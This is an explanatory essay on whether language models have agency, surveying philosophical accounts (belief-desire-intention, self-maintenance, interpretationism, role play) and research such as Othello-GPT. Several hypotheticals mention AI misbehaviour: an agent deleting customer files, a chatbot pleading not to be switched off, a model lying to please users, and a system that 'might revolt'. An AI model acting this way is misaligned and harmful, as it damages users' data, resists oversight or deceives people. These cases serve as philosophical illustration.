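# Whether Language Models Have Agency, and What Web Access and Tools Change

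## What a language model is and what the question about agency asks

Language models are the computer systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether these systems have agency, the capacity to act rather than just have events happen in them. Some hold that a language model only produces text and that people do all the acting. Others hold that a system that plans a task, works through it in steps and corrects its own errors is already acting in the full sense. The dispute sharpened once companies gave models web browsers, the ability to run code and accounts to act through, and began marketing the products as "agents". Part of the disagreement is about how the systems work, and a good part comes from uncertainty about what "agent" means and what exactly it applies to.

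### How a model produces text

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for each possible next token, a piece of text that may be a word or part of one.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) follows the input "Elephants don't play" through GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020 whose basic design later models largely share. Software splits the input into five tokens ("Ele", "phants", "don", "'t" and "play"). The network scores each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary, and a further step turns the highest scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token at random, weighted by these probabilities. "Chess" is the likely result, but the software can also pick the beginning of "video games". It adds the chosen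 token to the input and repeats the computation until it picks a special token that marks the end. Because the picks are random, the same question can get different answers.

The weights start out random, so an untrained network might rank "purple" first after "Elephants don't play". In pre-training, an algorithm measures the error between the network's probabilities and the token that came next in some existing text. It then works backwards through the network, nudging every weight in the direction that would have reduced the error. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion weights this way on about 300 billion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) describe such a model as highly capable but hardly useful, because it continues text plausibly without reliably following instructions or holding a conversation.

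Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on selected examples of requests with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers, people or other models score them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For mathematics and programming, developers also score worked solutions. Barandiaran and Almendros describe one method that grades each step of a solution and another, which the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, that generates several solutions to a problem and rewards the better ones. Reinforcement learning matters more to the debate about agency than pre-training does, because it can reward an output for its results rather than for resembling existing text.

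The objective used to train a system does not fully describe what the system does, just as the reproductive success that shaped the eye does not fully describe what eyes do. Many people nonetheless overlook post-training and infer from the first stage of training that a language model only predicts tokens, and so cannot reason or act. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. Rejecting the inference removes one quick argument against agency in language models but does not show that they have agency.

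### What a model retains

After training, the weights stay fixed until developers train the model again, so a conversation does not change them. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Within a conversation, the transcript serves as the notes, because the software feeds all of it back in for every new token (and keeps some intermediate results to save time). When a system carries something over from one conversation to the next, the surrounding software has saved some text, often a summary, and added it to the new input. For example, a chatbot can greet a returning user by name because the name is in its input.

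### Two uses of the word "agent"

Engineers have long used the word "agent" in different senses. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the term in AI research back to a 1973 paper and quotes a series of conflicting definitions. A 1999 textbook required only that an agent take sensory input from its environment and produce actions that affect that environment, usually without end. A thermostat meets this definition because it registers the temperature and switches the heating. Other definitions required more. In 1995 the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished a weak notion of agency (autonomy, responsiveness, initiative and interaction with other agents) from a stronger one that added knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. They warned that "agent" could become a "noise term". Bent's own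 definition would exclude both thermostats and basic chatbots, because it requires a lasting effect on the environment, goals that the system pursues in several steps, and some record of the environment's state that persists between interactions. Bent calls the degree to which a system meets these requirements "agenticness" and deliberately leaves the word "agency" to philosophers.

In philosophy, an agent is something that acts, and an action differs from a mere event. Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of one person who reaches for a bicycle and another who is pushed towards it by the wind. Both bodies move towards the bicycle, perhaps along the same path, but only the first person acts. Theories of agency disagree about what makes the difference, and a definition in terms of inputs and outputs does not address this.

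An argument can easily switch from the engineering sense of "agent" to the philosophical one. Imagine that a company's language agent, which is a language model inside a scaffold (the ordinary software that carries out the model's commands and returns the results), deletes a customer's files. The engineers are right to call the program an agent by their definition, because it takes in information and changes its surroundings. A manager then reasons that agents act, that whoever acts has a purpose, and that the program therefore meant to delete the files. But "act" in the engineers' definition required only an output with effects, while the manager's second step requires acting in the philosophical sense, as a person does when reaching for a bicycle. The same reasoning would imply that a thermostat means to warm the room. The program may still have had a purpose, but the manager's argument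 gives no reason to think it did.

Barandiaran and Almendros also criticize the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who describes systems like GPT as "agency without intelligence". Floridi counts anything that can perform actions without outside control as an agent. They find this too broad, because producing an output is not enough to make it an action. Floridi could answer that he is deliberately using "agent" in a weak sense. The two sides would then disagree about little until someone drew a conclusion that requires a stronger sense. A critic can also make the opposite mistake, by showing that a chatbot lacks real purposes and then concluding that it is harmless, although a program can delete files just as thoroughly without having purposes.

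### Agency, intelligence, consciousness, responsibility and autonomy

Debates about AI often confuse agency with four other things, one of which is intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros treat a bacterium that swims towards a higher concentration of sugar as a standard example of an agent, although it lacks the intelligence that exams test. On their account, language models are not agents, even though OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 showed "human-level performance" on many professional and academic exams. A reader may reject this account, but it is at least coherent, so a high test score alone cannot establish agency.

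Consciousness, which means having experiences that feel like something, is also distinct from agency. A hospital patient whom a nurse turns over in bed feels the movement but does not perform it. Millière and Buckner point out that even if systems built on language models have some limited agency, they are not necessarily conscious. In one survey, 67% of American adults attributed some degree of consciousness to ChatGPT, but Millière and Buckner see an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to have any.

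Moral responsibility requires more than action. A dog that takes a sausage from the table has acted, but its owner is the one who should apologize. Responsibility also depends on correctly identifying who acted. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) notes that people hold individuals responsible for what they themselves did and not for what others did. Anyone who wants to hold AI systems responsible for actions must therefore first establish which individual performed them.

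Autonomy, in its ordinary sense, is how far a system works without human direction or approval. A system can have a great deal of autonomy without showing any sign of agency. For example, a program that copies a firm's files to a second disk every night may run for years without anyone looking at it. Researchers have drawn up scales of autonomy for deployed AI systems, but a high place on such a scale doesn't settle whether the system is an agent. Some writers tie autonomy more closely to agency. Barandiaran and Almendros call systems like the file-copying program merely automatic and reserve "autonomous" for systems that define their own identity and norms, so in their usage only autonomous systems are agents.

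### What the question could be about

Someone who asks whether "the model" is an agent has to define agency and say what the definition applies to. Beckmann and Butlin use the term "individuation problem" for the closely related question of which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind. For agency, the main candidates are the stored weights, one running conversation, the character the model presents, the model with its scaffold, and the model together with its user.

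The stored weights are the most obvious candidate for the agent, but among the weakest. They define an abstract function, which does nothing until a computer runs it. Beckmann and Butlin report three objections from the philosopher David Chalmers: abstract functions need not exist anywhere in the world, they do not change during a conversation as a participant would, and the same weights produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The hardware is not a much better candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run on servers in New York, Texas and California, and a single processor may serve many conversations at once.

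A running conversation is a more unified candidate for agency. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users talk to "quasi-agents", virtual entities that belong to the thread of a conversation and its memory. Beckmann and Butlin prefer a slightly smaller unit, one model's part in one conversation. If a service switches models halfway through, the interlocutor stays the same on Chalmers's view, while on Beckmann and Butlin's view a new one takes over.

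Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, denies that there is a lasting interlocutor, because only the transcript and the unchanging weights connect one step of the computation to the next. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the network also passes internal signals forward from earlier tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on these signals through 64,000 channels (8 per layer, 80 layers, 100 earlier positions), each carrying 128 numbers. A computer could recompute all these signals from the transcript and the weights, so they add no information beyond those two. Later steps still depend causally on earlier ones through many channels, but whether that makes one continuing agent depends on how much causal connection should count toward an agent's continuity.

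Most users mean the character when they say "Claude". Post-training and the system prompt, which is a set of instructions the developer places before the conversation, give the model a fairly steady persona with a tone and apparent values. Loi (2026) argues in *This Is So Claude!* that such a character and its bearer can each exist without the other. Another model, or a human parodist, can reproduce the character, and a conversation can continue after the character has changed. If the character is the candidate for agency, another objection is that its goals are only those of a part in a play, which bears on whether a model has beliefs and desires of its own.

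With a scaffold, the system includes stored notes, instructions and the means to carry out commands such as a web search, and it may run over many sessions. This continuity can mislead an observer who sees only a smooth exchange about which character is present. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes experiments that removed the system-level instructions that kept a long-running agent in its persona. The agent could then resume a seemingly suitable conversation while identifying itself as the underlying model, with words such as "I'm Claude, an AI assistant". This did not always happen, because a rich earlier conversation could sustain the persona for a while.

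The last candidate includes the user. When a person begins a sentence, the model completes it, and the person keeps half of the result, it is hard to attribute the sentence to either of them. Barandiaran and Almendros coin the term "midtended" agency for such cases, which they consider closer to forming an intention than to using an instrument. The pair clearly contains an agent, but it is uncertain whether the action belongs to the person alone.

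We can reach different verdicts about these candidates even when the facts and the definition of agency stay the same. Suppose a user asks a language agent to find and buy the cheapest train ticket to Madrid, and agency means, for now, steady pursuit of a goal. The weights pursue no single goal, since they are serving thousands of unrelated requests at the same time. The conversation keeps to one aim from start to finish. Only the model with its scaffold can buy the ticket, because the model by itself only produces text. The wish to go to Madrid came from the user. Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct way to draw the boundary.

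### Four accounts of agency

There are four competing accounts of what separates an action from an event. On the most familiar account in philosophy, an agent acts when its beliefs, desires and intentions cause what it does. On the self-maintenance account, which Barandiaran and Almendros apply to language models, a system is an agent only if it keeps itself in existence, takes its norms from what its survival requires, and regulates how it interacts with its surroundings accordingly. On Patrick Butlin's learning account, as Millière and Buckner summarise it, a system is an agent if it can learn to select outputs because they help to achieve a goal over several steps. On the interpretationist account, a system has beliefs and desires, and acts on them, if we can predict its behaviour well enough by attributing them to it.

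## Agency as acting on beliefs, desires and intentions

The account of agency based on beliefs, desires and intentions owes most to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe argued that the same action can be intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Her example is a man who pumps water into the tank of a house, knowing that the water is poisoned. Moving his arm, working the pump, filling the tank and poisoning the people inside are four descriptions of a single event. He is also casting a shadow on the rocks behind him. He can give a reason for pumping, but if someone asks why he is casting the shadow, he can only answer that he had not noticed it.

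Davidson turned this into a test in "Agency" (1971), where he argued that an event is somebody's action if it is intentional under at least one description. A man who empties a cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, does not intentionally spill coffee, but he acts because he intentionally empties the cup. If a passer-by knocks his elbow and the coffee spills, he has not acted, since he did not intend to do anything. The same test applies to software. Suppose a user tells a language agent to free some disk space, and it deletes a folder of customer records that it has misclassified as temporary files. The deletion was a mistake, but it was still an action if the agent was intentionally freeing disk space, whether or not it meant to destroy the records.

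Davidson explained what makes an action intentional in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). A person acts for a reason when she wants something, believes a certain act will help her get it, and does it because of that want and belief. He took this "because" to be causal, which Anscombe did not accept. A woman may have two good reasons for walking to work, getting exercise and saving the bus fare, but walk only to save the fare. Both reasons would justify the walk, and Davidson thought only causation could distinguish the one she acted on.

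However, a belief and a desire can cause a movement without making it intentional. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and believes that loosening his grip would do it. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hand slips. They caused the other man's fall, but he did not let go on purpose. Davidson concluded that the belief and desire must cause the action in the right way, and he doubted that anyone could say exactly what that way is.

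Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that beliefs and desires leave out intentions, which people rely on every day to settle what to do. Someone may want both to go to the sea on Saturday and to finish a report. Once she intends to go to the sea, she stops weighing the two, looks up trains, and turns down an invitation for the same afternoon. She reconsiders only if something important changes. Intentions in this sense are fairly stable plans, which people fill in with smaller steps and keep consistent with one another.

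With this theory in hand, the case for agency in language models runs as follows:

1. A system acts when its own beliefs and desires cause what it does in the right way.
2. Some language models have beliefs, because internal states that represent the world help to cause their outputs.
3. Some language models have desires, because they are stably disposed to produce outputs that promote a particular result.
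4. In some models that have both, the beliefs and desires together cause outputs in the right way.
5. Therefore, some language models act.

Most of the dispute concerns the premise about beliefs and the premise about desires, and the evidence for beliefs is much better.

### Do language models have beliefs?

Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), first ask whether anything inside a model represents the world. Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a representation, so they collect five conditions from rival theories and argue that language models meet all of them. The state must carry information about something, help cause the system's behaviour, and play a part in something like ordinary reasoning. The relations among such states must mirror the relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Some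 process of selection, such as evolution, must also have produced the states and given them their function.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues built in 2023. Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. The researchers trained the model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3 D3", without telling it the rules or that there was a board. It learned to continue the lists with legal moves, although there are far too many possible games to memorise. The researchers then trained small separate programs, called probes, to identify whether each square was black, white or empty using only the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

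This shows that the activations carry information about the board, but the model might not use it. A powerful enough probe could recover the list of moves from the activations and work out the board using rules of Othello it had learned in its own training. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations to change a square from, for example, black to white. The model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board, even when that position could never arise in a legal game. The model was therefore using the states that the probes had found. It also played just as well in a quarter of possible games that the researchers had left out of its training, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

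Goldstein and Levinstein also report related findings about general language models, beyond Othello-GPT. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that the activations of Meta's Llama-2 models encode where places are and when events happened, closely following real geography and chronology. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples that matched names for shades of red to numerical colour codes, and the model could then match names for shades of blue. It had apparently learned from text alone how colours relate to one another, which is what the mirroring condition requires. As for selection, training keeps the weights that reduce error. The adjustments are not random, unlike mutations, but Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why that should matter.

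Othello-GPT does less well on the condition about reasoning. Other researchers have found evidence that it works out its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this may make its behaviour "less psychological", and they suggest that language models often have representations, but very complicated ones that depend on context. They also admit that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the five conditions to some degree, but claim that language models meet them to a much higher degree.

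Representing something does not amount to believing in it, since a person can represent a unicorn in detail without believing that unicorns exist. Goldstein and Levinstein mention a further requirement, that the model mark some of its representations as true and use the mark to determine its output. Several researchers claim to have found such a mark, but Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann have argued that their studies are flawed. A belief must also guide behaviour in combination with what the believer wants. Othello-GPT's detailed representation of the board gives us no reason to think that it wants to win, because the researchers trained it to continue lists of moves, not to win.

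### Do they have desires?

Interpretationism and representationalism give different tests for desire. Under interpretationism, a system has desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Representationalism also requires an internal state that represents the thing desired and plays the right part in producing behaviour. One suitable output is not enough to pass either test, because a desire is a disposition to do many different things. Someone who wants a drink may open the fridge, walk to a shop or ask a friend, depending on where they believe a drink can be found.

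One worry is that a system that only produces text cannot do enough to count as wanting anything. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who could act only by typing would still have beliefs and desires, and that some models already control robots. For example, Google's PaLM-E can direct a robot to fetch a bag of crisps from a counter when a user asks.

Goldstein and Levinstein find suggestive evidence in economic games that language models can use game theory to deal with other agents. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to share a sum of money with a responder, who accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues found that an earlier version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers if it had previously played the responder. GPT-4 did not change its offers in this way, but it asked for less as a responder after playing the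 proposer. However, everything in a model's input affects its output, so these changes may show only that the text of the earlier game was still in the input.

Language agents that write software provide stronger evidence. They break a task into parts, write code, run tests, and try something else when a test fails. They often follow a list of steps that they wrote at the start, which looks very much like a plan in Bratman's sense. Goldstein and Levinstein nonetheless give three reasons for caution. First, the goal comes from the user's instructions. Second, beliefs do not build up from one session to the next unless the scaffold saves notes. Third, pre-training, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's request all shape the behaviour, with no clear order of priority among them, so what looks like one set of desires may be a mix of several.

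Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious threat. A small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They offer two replies. Each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that an instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poem another instance is writing. Or the model may have a single goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people to achieve it. Contradictory answers would then be evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs.

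We could explain any answer by saying that the model thought it would please the user, so appealing to a hidden goal explains something only if it predicts behaviour in advance, for instance that the model will give up a correct answer when the user seems annoyed. Treating each conversation as an agent is easier to test, because we need only check whether behaviour is stable within one conversation. Goldstein and Levinstein propose changing the prompts in game experiments to see whether a model's strategy stays the same, and they conclude that the evidence so far does not settle whether language models have desires. They expect the question to eventually be easier for representationalists, because researchers can inspect a model's internal states far more completely than a person's.

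### The case for attributing beliefs and desires

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, think this procedure starts in the wrong place. They begin with what anyone can observe. When asked for the capital of France, ChatGPT understands the question and answers that it is Paris. When corrected, it acknowledges the mistake and revises its answer. They reason from there by ordinary inferences. Answering a question is a speech act, and speech acts are actions. Acting requires intentions, and intentions require goals. Reliably giving correct answers requires knowledge, and knowledge requires belief. They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

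They also reject two common arguments on the other side. They say that calling a language model "just autocomplete" comes close to the redescription fallacy, like saying that a van Gogh is just pigment in oil. In their view, people who point to the models' strange mistakes forget that children also make up answers and walk off in the middle of conversations, and no one doubts that children have minds.

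Cappelen and Dever infer intentions from the observation that ChatGPT answers questions, and this observation is the weak point of their argument. On Davidson's theory, an output counts as an action only if a belief and a desire caused it. Someone who accepts that theory and doubts that ChatGPT has desires will therefore say that it only seems to answer. Cappelen and Dever reply that we don't ask for a theory of mind or a brain scan before accepting that another person has answered us, and that it is unfair to ask for either here. This is a good reason to take the observation seriously, but observations of this kind can be wrong. In the 1960s, people readily attributed understanding to ELIZA, a simple program that turned users' statements back into questions.

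In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald start from the rival view that a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written and has no beliefs or desires, rather than assuming that models answer questions. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare only because its author did. Lederman and Mahowald call this derivative meaning, in contrast to the basic meaning of words that come directly from an agent. They argue that even a completely new sentence from a language model can have derivative meaning, because the model takes its words from human texts and is sensitive, through its training, to what makes those texts intelligible.

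New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but no human author had used it for him, so the model cannot have copied the reference. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to something with it. If the model had such an intention, that would fully explain how the name refers.

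Lederman and Mahowald also consider whether the intention could belong to a person instead: a rater, a creator, the user or the reader. Raters scored the model's answers in post-training, but the paper expects that a model without that training could also do the task. As for the creators, one team might build a model to measure the probability of sentences and another might build the same model as a chatbot, and it would be odd if only the names the chatbot produced referred to anything. The user's intention may not be needed either, since a random process could by chance produce the same prompt. Lederman and Mahowald think the reader is the most promising option, but readers can also find meaning in marks that the wind has made in sand.

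Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the new names are some evidence that language models have intentions, at least if interpretationism is true. They also have some sympathy for the alternative, that the new names mean nothing.

### Missing intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept that alternative and extend it to everything a language model produces. If an ant crawling in the sand traces the words "A bat is stuck in the window", a passer-by will read them as a sentence, but the ant has not said anything. Readers treat a chatbot's output the same way, pretending that a competent speaker produced it. They have good reason to continue, since this often leads them to true beliefs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call the result "ersatz meaning". On this view, "Marion Starlight" refers to Robespierre only in the sense that readers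 take it to.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that in ordinary speech, a speaker's intention helps determine what she says. When a woman says that a bat is stuck in the window, she may mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment. If she believes it is an animal and it turns out to be a baseball bat, most people will judge that she said something false, even if all her listeners thought of the baseball bat. They argue that a language model has no such intentions, because it encodes the letters of "bat" as the same list of numbers whatever the word means and learned only how pieces of text tend to follow one another. They add that the same kind of network could equally process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish.

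The claim about the list of numbers holds only for the first step of the computation. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain, each layer of the network updates the numbers for a word using the words before it, so the numbers for "bat" after a question about flying mammals differ from those after a question about cricket. The comparison with fish brains is not decisive either, since what a network represents may depend on its training as well as its design. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also say that a model has no memories of places, such as Jackson Heights in New York, to consult when someone asks for directions, but Llama-2's internal map of the world is evidence against such a general claim.

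The intentions they require are also modest. An implicit intention, for them, is a connection from an internal representation to the speaker's behaviour, and the speaker need not think about communication at all. Experimenters can look for such connections in a language model by editing an internal state and checking whether the output changes, as they did with Othello-GPT. The objection therefore depends on whether models represent the things their words are about, and on that question the evidence favours Goldstein and Levinstein. An intention in Bratman's fuller sense, a plan that resists reconsideration, would be harder to establish.

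### Sampling and choosing

Another objection, from Keshet (2026) in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, is that drawing each token at random does not give the result an author, though it may look like choosing among alternatives. A person who chooses takes the choice as her own and can defend it or take it back. Keshet adds that models which work through intermediate steps before answering only generate more text in the same way, and that selecting the most frequent of several solutions is not recognising a good reason.

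Keshet is right that a random draw is not a choice, but the draw is only the last step, and developers can remove it by always taking the most probable token. If the system makes choices, it must make them in the computation that assigns probabilities to tokens, which Keshet's argument about sampling does not address. There is some evidence of planning in that computation. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work in which researchers found that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku activates possible rhyming words before it writes the line that leads up to them. Keshet also describes training as learning to predict the next token, with sampling used only afterwards. That fits pre-training but not reinforcement learning, which uses answers the model itself has produced.

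Keshet's deeper objection concerns the source of meaning. If someone sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog for the person who has it. Philosophers call this intrinsic intentionality ("intentionality" here means being about something, not being deliberate). A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is derived. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but has not made a mistake. In Keshet's view, language models also have only derived intentionality. They can argue for keeping promises in one conversation and for breaking them in another, but cannot treat either argument as binding.

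One reply is that Othello-GPT's representation of the board did not depend on a human interpreter. It guided the model's moves before anyone looked for it, and it could be wrong about the board, as it was after the researchers edited it. This is not quite enough, because the metal strip in a thermostat also works whether or not anyone is looking. Defenders of the models must add something, such as that training selected these states for tracking the board, or that the model uses them in much richer ways than a thermostat uses its strip. Keshet would answer that none of this makes the board matter to the model. The disagreement is then about whether a state's history and use are enough to give it meaning for a system, and further experiments of the same kind will not resolve it.

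Keshet's conclusion also concerns only the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires, which involves commitments that an agent can answer for. His argument could be right about responsibility and still leave open whether language models act in Davidson's sense. Only the claim about intrinsic intentionality, if correct, also counts against their having beliefs and desires.

### Borrowed goals and played parts

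Where a desire came from does not determine whether it is a desire. Children take over many of their wishes from their parents, and an employee who adopts a client's goal may pursue it with determination. So if a model has something like desires, they could still count as desires even though it learned to write about wanting things from people and pursues a task because a user asked it to. A stronger objection is that human texts express every sort of wish, including contradictory ones, and a model can continue all of them. If the prompt alone determines which wish appears, there may be no wish that belongs to the model.

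In "Role play with large language models" (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. The prompt sets a scene, and the model continues it as such a character would. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A chatbot says that it has thought of an object, answers a series of questions and finally reveals the object. If the user goes back one step and has the final answer generated again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits the earlier answers. Unlike a person playing honestly, it did not settle on one object at the start. In the same way, a chatbot that pleads not to be switched off may be playing a character who wants to survive, and Shanahan and his co-authors deny that there is a further agent behind the character with wishes of its own.

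The comparison with acting is helpful but imperfect. An actor who plays Macbeth does not want to be king of Scotland, but he does want to give a good performance, and his own intentions make it a performance. If nothing behind the chatbot's character has intentions, the model cannot literally be pretending, and "role play" describes only how the output looks. If the model does intend to play the part, it has at least one intention of its own.

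Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, takes a view close to this second possibility. Although he deliberately adopts a generous, interpretationist standard, he concludes that language models have only a limited range of mental states and perform "only one type of intentional action". That action is plausibly giving a suitable reply. When ChatGPT told him that Balzac married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine, we might suppose that it wanted to inform him about Balzac. But it may be enough to suppose that it was making an appropriate move in a conversation, and that it would have made a quite different one if he had asked for a story in which Balzac married in Rome.

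Chalmers suggests looking for the character's desires in the quasi-agents he thinks we talk to. These have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which means that their behaviour can be interpreted in terms of beliefs and desires, whether or not they really have any. We can therefore say that a particular conversation quasi-wants something without first deciding what a real desire requires. An interpretationist will count a good enough quasi-desire as a desire, while a representationalist will want to know what is going on inside the system.

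Macbeth's ambition belongs to nobody real, because no one on the stage does what an ambitious man would do except within the limits of the script. A chatbot character's desire, however, can belong to something real. Suppose a company uses one model for two assistants, prompting one to be a careful archivist who wants to keep old files and the other to be a tidy administrator who wants to get rid of them. If a user asks each what should happen to last year's drafts, the archivist would prefer to keep them and the administrator to delete them.

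The stored weights are the same in both cases, so attributing either preference to them would be pointless. Attributing both would be no better, since we could not predict anything without knowing the prompt. The weights may still support a more general disposition, such as acting as the prompt describes or pleasing the user. If both users become annoyed, a system that aims to please will give way in both conversations, while one that acts as the prompt describes will keep to its assigned role.

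We can then look at each conversation separately. Suppose that in one of them the archivist can run commands. Without being reminded, it copies the drafts before reorganising a folder, objects to a script that would erase them, and chooses a slower method because the fast one might damage them. A desire to keep the drafts explains all these choices, so an interpretationist has good reason to say that this conversation has that desire. But if the archivist agrees to delete everything when the user rewords the question, it stated a preference without having the desire. A representationalist would also look for an internal state that represents keeping the drafts, and would edit it to see whether the choices change.

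The administrator's opposite desire would not make the archivist's any less real, just as two employees of the same firm can want different things. But the archivist's desire would end with the conversation unless the scaffold carried it over. The role-play objection is a good reason not to take a model's description of its own wishes at face value, but it doesn't show that a character's wishes can never be the real causes of what a system does. Whether they are depends on how the system behaves when the wording, the pressure and the available means change.

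## Agency as self-maintenance and as learning from one's own actions

Biologists describe bacteria as searching for food, though few people would say that bacteria have beliefs or intentions. If a bacterium acts at all, its agency must rest on something simpler than a plan. Some philosophers think this simpler basis is the way living things keep themselves in existence, and others think it is the way animals learn from the results of their actions. Both ideas can be applied to language models without first settling whether a model has desires, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether current commercial chatbots are agents.

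### Staying in existence

Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde set out the self-maintenance account in "Defining Agency" (2009). They compared definitions from software engineering, robotics, psychology and philosophy, and found a common core: "a system doing something by itself according to some goals or norms". Barandiaran and Almendros take over the three conditions that the earlier paper drew from this phrase. Each is necessary for agency, and together they are sufficient:

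- **Individuality:** the system produces or at least sustains itself, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- **Normativity:** what the system needs in order to continue sets a standard by which things go well or badly for it.
- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system, rather than its surroundings, is the source of what it does, and it regulates its exchanges with them by that standard.

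A bacterium in sugary water meets all three. It takes in molecules and uses them to build more of itself, including the membrane that stops its contents from drifting away. Sugar is therefore good for the bacterium, and a chemical that dissolves the membrane is bad for it, whether or not anyone is there to judge. It also steers. *Escherichia coli* swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, tumbles, and heads off in a random direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar concentration is higher than it was a few seconds before, so on the whole it moves towards the sugar. If a current carried it to the same place, the bacterium would not be the source of the movement.

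Barandiaran and Almendros extend the account beyond metabolism to habits. Habits, they argue, can also sustain themselves, since practising something strengthens the habit and the habit leads to more practice. A person is partly a network of such habits, and many of her standards come from keeping that network going. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to get his sentences right because writing good philosophy is part of who he is. The extension matters because people often act against their biological interests, as a hunger striker does when she harms her body for a cause she identifies with.

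### Three conditions applied to language models

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models do not meet the requirement of individuality, because people build, power and repair the machines and it is hard to say what the self-sustaining system would be. They add that a model is not directly affected by its own activity. This is true of a model in use, whose weights stay fixed, but in reinforcement learning the model's own answers help determine how its weights change. Those changes still do not help keep the model in existence. *Position* (2025) raises a related doubt. It considers the identity, continuity and consistency of language agents too unstable for us to treat these systems as normal agents, and recommends measuring these properties before, during and after deployment.

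Barandiaran and Almendros argue that models also fail on normativity, because a model does not start to fall apart when it answers badly, and the standards that shaped it came from an error measure and rewards that its developers chose. As evidence, they note that models repeat unproductive answers and can find their own mistakes when a user asks, but never notice them otherwise. This evidence is out of date, since coding agents now respond to failed tests without a user pointing out the problem. The more basic claim still holds, because a failed test is bad for the user who wants a working program, but much less clearly bad for the agent. Barandiaran and Almendros deny that a model's behaviour is purposeful. They call it "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts that people wrote with purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because later training keeps it within limits that people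 accept.

Barandiaran and Almendros consider interactional asymmetry partly met. A bare model does nothing until it receives a prompt, and then it passively runs through its computation. But each token it produces becomes part of its next input, and memory and tools extend this effect. For example, a system that writes itself a list of steps and then follows the list is responding to its own output. Barandiaran and Almendros still do not consider this agency, because the system has no norms of its own by which to regulate what it does.

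### The interlocutor automaton

Barandiaran and Almendros propose calling a model like ChatGPT an "interlocutor automaton", though they do not conclude that language models are trivial. An automaton is automatic but not autonomous, like the program that copies a firm's files every night. Its operations have a purpose only because someone outside the machine defines one, whereas an agent defines the purpose of its own actions. Barandiaran and Almendros use "task" for anything a machine can perform as an operation and a person can perform as an action, such as translating a letter.

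"Interlocutor" has two meanings here. ChatGPT takes part in conversations, and it also stands between people and an enormous body of digitised writing, like a library that talks. People can hold an imaginary conversation with an absent friend by making up the friend's replies. With a chatbot, the replies come from outside, but users still imagine someone behind them. The conversation can therefore be a genuine experience for the user even if there is no agent on the other side.

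The comparison to a library needs the word "automaton" because an ordinary library cannot take orders. A user can give a language model a goal in everyday language, and the model can partly check whether a result fits that goal and issue commands to itself and to other models. Barandiaran and Almendros ask whether such a system could efficiently complete tasks of many steps without genuine agency, and leave the question open. Chai and Railton (2025) report in *Agency in Humans and AI* that coding agents are already in commercial use, so anyone who accepts the self-maintenance account now has good reason to answer yes. Barandiaran and Almendros also suggest that the lack of agency may be a safety feature, since a system that could create its own norms might accept commands but might also revolt.

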